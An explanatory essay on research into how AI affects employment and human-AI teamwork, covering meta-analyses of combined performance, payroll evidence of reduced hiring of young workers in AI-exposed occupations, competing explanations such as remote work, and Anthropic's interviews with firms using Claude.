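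People behave responsibly partly because they fear losing something. A surgeon who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful that a machine without wants does not have. But the machine's owner can lose money, so a government could hold the owner liable for its mistakes and let the owner decide whom to employ. In the example, the machine makes two mistakes a day. If each cost the owner 500 in compensation, catching both would save 1,000 a day, but the 42 officials who review its work, paid 150 a day each, would cost 6,300, so liability alone would not give the owner enough reason to employ them.

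Whether the law should require the officials anyway depends on what they are for. If their purpose is to prevent mistakes, the case for them weakens as the machine improves. Susskind points out that any moral argument that gives weight to results weakens in the same way, including the argument that people can explain their decisions better. A doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis may appeal to instinct, and a machine might eventually give better reasons. But if applicants have a right to have a person consider their case, a more accurate machine doesn't remove that right, and the office still needs enough people to read the applications.

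## What the evidence on jobs and teamwork shows so far

An official who reviews a machine's decisions improves them only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving the same task to people, to an AI system and to both together. But such experiments can't show how many officials an office will employ, because that also depends on costs, demand and the officials' other work. To study jobs, economists use company records of output, hiring and pay, and what managers tell them.

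### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from over 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

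Suppose an official working alone decides 75 of 100 benefits applications correctly, and an AI system working alone decides 85 correctly. When the official reviews the AI's decisions, she corrects five errors but also reverses ten correct decisions, so together they get 80 right. That is better than the official does alone, but the office would get more decisions right by using the AI alone.

The same three researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI, which produces text, code or pictures. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means a random person with AI would outperform a random person without it about 65% of the time. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the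 person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether teamwork has got worse since the first review, but there is no sign that newer AI has fixed the problem.

People gained most from AI on tasks where the AI was better than they were, which are also the tasks where an employer has the most reason to use the AI alone. Results from a study that measures only how much AI helps its users can therefore look like good news for workers when they are partly a sign that the employer could replace those workers.

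Combinations performed better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. For example, a lawyer might have AI search for precedents and then decide herself which ones to use, instead of both drafting the same argument. Licklider and Simon would have expected this result. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such patterns without correcting for the number of tests.

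For the 2026 review, AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and copied out the figures, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 83% of the decisions made after a full reading and found no errors in the figures copied from the 30 papers it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that different models may still make similar errors.

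A more serious limitation is that the review covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to use models that are at least a year old by publication. Experiments also need tasks that can be scored. METR found that AI agents do best on work a computer can check, so these experiments may overstate how often AI does better without people.

### From faster work to more output

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied over 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. The assistant raised their productivity by 15% on average and by about 30% for novices.

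Whether a company then needs fewer agents depends on how many calls it gets. If it needed 115 agents to answer its calls, it now needs 100. It would keep all 115 only if it had 15% more calls to answer, and customers don't have more problems just because support is cheaper to provide.

Because novices gained more, a company might hire more beginners or fewer. As in Autor and Thompson's research, that depends on whether AI takes over the experts' tasks or the simple calls that beginners used to practise on. The study followed people who already had the job, so it cannot show how many others the company decided not to hire.

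Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. One possible reason is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go on writing code and the rest on design, testing and review. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the release takes about 77 hours, and the same team can make 30% more of them. Design, testing and review then limit further gains, so the time of the people who do them becomes more valuable until machines can do that work too.

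Another possibility is that AI makes it easy to write code that few people need. At Anthropic, the number of saved code changes per engineer grew fivefold in six months, according to People Matters' *Anthropic's junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*. The company warned against taking such gains as proof of better business results.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Many economists look for effects on employment by rating each occupation on how much of its work AI could do or already does. By this measure, a software developer's job is highly exposed to AI and a roofer's is not. The economists then check whether employment has grown more slowly in the highly exposed occupations. An overview by the think tank Brookings describes several such studies.

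In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) applied the method to records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure.

Recent research has found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. Earlier research, including work by Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at the Yale Budget Lab, also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

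The youngest workers did much worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

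Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring less. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, of whom 30 leave or get promoted each year. If it cuts its annual hiring from 30 to 20, it will have 90 juniors a year later without dismissing anyone. In the ADP data, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in exposed occupations as in others.

Employers also adjusted the number of jobs rather than base pay. In Yango's formula, everyone keeps working and wages change instead. If employers keep pay the same but stop hiring beginners, average wages will be a poor measure of whether AI is replacing people.

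SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, presents customer service as one of two AI-exposed occupations where employment fell for younger workers but held steady or grew for older ones. Yet novices gained the most from the AI assistant in the earlier study. Both findings can be true if AI helps the beginners who get hired but reduces how many a company needs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down more easily than knowledge people pick up through practice. Beginners bring the first kind from their education. A new accountant knows the rules on expenses, but an experienced one may also know which client tends to hold back invoices. If so, AI would take over much of the routine work that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive.

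They also tried to separate the two effects directly, using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Roughly, asking Claude to write a report and using the result counts as automation, while going back and forth over a draft counts as complementary use. Young workers' employment did worse where automation was more common, by about 10 percentage points per standard deviation. Employment of workers aged 41 to 49 did slightly better where complementary use was more common, by about 2.4 points per standard deviation.

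Of these studies, this one comes closest to observing substitution and complementarity separately, and its results are what one would expect if AI were causing both. But the way someone uses a chatbot may not match the economic effect of that use. A solicitor who hands routine letters to Claude may take on more clients and hire an assistant, while an editor who works through every draft with Claude may end up doing the work of two people.

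### Remote work, interest rates and degrees

Jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have been too quick to blame AI for a decline in junior hiring that may come from remote work. Beginners who work from home get less help from colleagues, which could make employers less willing to train them.

Lambert and Schindler analyze 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They use difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time between groups. Suppose juniors' share of new hires falls from 30% to 20% in an occupation that went remote, and from 30% to 27% in one that did not. The method attributes the extra 7-point fall to remote work. This assumes that the two occupations would otherwise have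 changed in the same way.

If the first occupation was also more exposed to AI, economists can't tell from this comparison whether AI or remote work caused the fall. They need jobs that AI could affect but that can't be done remotely, or the reverse. A hospital receptionist, for example, does a lot of paperwork that AI could do but has to be on site when patients arrive. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* reports that the decline follows remote and hybrid working more closely than it follows AI.

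The timing also fits, because junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Research at the US Federal Reserve, covered by Fortune (2026), supports a similar explanation. The gap between younger and older workers' unemployment soon returned to normal in jobs that require physical presence, such as nursing, but not in jobs that people can do remotely. The researchers estimate that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

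Other critics of the Stanford research, including economists at Google, have blamed higher interest rates, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). Expensive borrowing might have hurt technology companies and other employers of young graduates especially badly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table shows how much worse young workers' employment did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges follow from the study's standard errors.

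| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap. Adjusting for remote work, using a measure from Lambert and Schindler, removes about a seventh of it, and adjusting for education removes half. With all three adjustments, the data are consistent with anything from a large gap to none.

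The result for education is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as a poor job market for office workers in general. Or AI may mainly affect the work that graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against the first explanation.

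Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. By November 2022 exposed occupations were roughly back to their earlier relative position, so their later decline was not simply a return to normal. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The big shift to remote work happened years earlier, so it is a poor explanation for the recent growth unless its effects were slow to appear. AI agents improved quickly over the same period. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody can say with confidence how much.

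The two sides also measure different things. Lambert and Schindler study who gets hired in four countries up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people employed at a set of American firms up to mid-2026. Remote work could have started a decline in junior hiring that AI then prolonged. Forked Lightning suggests a more direct connection, that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks people could hand over online, which made those tasks easier to hand to AI.

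### Why other records show less

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used Danish records to study what happened to workers as AI spread. According to The Decoder, their study of 25,000 workers found no measurable changes in wages or working hours, even though many people used AI.

The Danish and American results are more compatible than they seem. The Danish study looked at pay and hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no adjustment in base pay. A young person who isn't hired does not show up in the data as a worker with lower wages. Averages can also hide a large effect on a small group. If young people in exposed jobs make up 5% of the workforce and their number falls by 19%, total employment falls by less than 1%. The Danish study also predates the AI agents of 2026.

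Economists sometimes compare people or firms that use AI with ones that don't, which avoids rating whole occupations. But these comparisons can also mislead. Suppose a growing law firm buys AI because it has more work than its staff can handle. It will probably hire more people than a struggling rival without AI, although AI did not cause the difference. If the growing firm then takes clients from the rival, the rival may lay people off, and the comparison will make AI look good for jobs even if the two firms together employ fewer people.

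Another study, by Anthropic's economists, found that 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs in highly exposed occupations less often after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder reports that the rate fell by 14% on average, with no comparable fall among workers over 25. This agrees with the payroll data that young workers in exposed occupations are affected and that hiring is an important part of the effect. But the result was barely statistically significant, and the economists note that some of the young people who didn't get these jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to education.

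### What 58 firms told Anthropic

Payroll records show how many people a firm employs, but not how many it would have employed without AI. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory tried to find out through 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. The companies ranged from dental practices and a trucking company to hedge funds. Interviewees reported few layoffs but a good deal of reduced hiring.

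| What AI led the firm to do | Firms, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Eliminate a role and lay someone off | 2 |
| Push out staff who refused to use AI | 5 |
| Cut contractors | 9 |
| Hire more people, mostly to introduce and support AI | 10 |
| Hire fewer people than it otherwise would | About two thirds |

These counts come from Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (a Hungarian article on the report) and Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Some firms belong in more than one row.

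All 58 firms were Anthropic's customers, and the economists chose them for variety, not at random. Firms that tried Claude and gave up on it are probably missing, so the sample may exaggerate both how much AI helps workers and how much it replaces them. The interviewees also probably didn't include people who had lost their jobs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that its product rarely causes layoffs, but a less obvious interest in reporting that it reduces hiring.

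The most common answer in the table is also the hardest to check. Suppose a firm grows from 20 employees to 30 and its manager says it would have hired ten more without AI. That answer suggests that AI replaced ten people, even though payroll records show the firm growing. But without AI, the firm might never have won the customers that let it grow to 30. Six start-ups built around AI estimated that, on average, they would need four times as many staff without it, but it is unclear whether firms like these could have existed at that size.

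Contractors fared worst. One financial company let go well over 100 overseas contractors who processed data or wrote software. Qubit reports that such work is easy to describe precisely, which is why companies could send it abroad and can now give it to AI. American payroll data would miss these losses, so the lack of widespread job losses in the ADP records does not mean that American firms are replacing few people.

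Some firms also used AI to do work that nobody had done before. A dental practice now has an AI agent answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. Among about 300 uses of AI in the study, 55% let the firm do more or better work, but 19% had no clear benefit, according to Inc. Russia. In some of those cases, people spent the time they saved checking the AI's output. In others, a later step in the process could not keep up. The most common complaint was the amount of AI output that people had to check. The same kind of bottleneck may explain why software releases rose only slightly.

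The firms that reported the greatest benefits had usually reorganised their work. Software developers, for example, designed products and talked to customers as well as writing code. Managers moved employees whose tasks AI had taken over into work that AI could not yet do, such as looking after clients or making decisions. That is a good outcome for those employees, but they will have to move again if AI becomes able to do the new work too.

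Anthropic's recruitment may be an early sign of how AI will affect hiring. People Matters reports that juniors' share of technical hires there fell from 27% to 9%, while total technical hiring rose. About a third of the managers of machine-learning staff said they had hired less because of AI. But Anthropic builds AI and is growing very fast, so it is not a typical employer, and it may have other reasons to prefer experienced people.

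### Partial automation and the role of motives

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that radiologists are now in short supply, partly because the population is ageing. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that regulators have cleared, but radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and explain the results to other people.

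Radiology is good evidence that an occupation can thrive after a machine takes over some of its important tasks, but poor evidence about what would happen if a machine could do all of them. Every employment study here has the same limitation, because the records cover less than four years since ChatGPT and people still do part of almost every job. The models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh also imply that healthy employment figures at this stage are weak evidence about full automation. The studies also do not track the labour share, which can fall while jobs and wages grow.

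They also can't show what difference machines' lack of motives makes. When a company replaces a contractor with AI, the AI wants no pay, but it is also faster, knows different things and can work on many files at once. To isolate the effect of motives, researchers would need to compare two workers with the same abilities and cost, only one of which wanted anything for itself, and payroll records contain no such pair.

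The interviews do contain evidence about human motives. Inc. Russia describes a company that hoped AI would let it cut its planned hiring of claims processors by 90%. Its staff still spent more than ten minutes checking some claims, although two minutes would now have been enough. Elsewhere, experts were reluctant to help build systems that might replace them, and one manager complained that employees used the ten hours a week AI saved them to walk their dogs. Another manager checked every morning how much each person had done each hour. In some of these firms, workers' motives slowed automation but also gave managers a reason to want more of it.

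According to People Matters, hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly look for "judgment and commitment" in applicants and care less about the skills that AI has automated. Commitment is a motive, so the managers may look for it because wanting something makes people more valuable beside machines that want nothing. But employers also have to look for commitment because people without it might coast or leave. The hiring data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.
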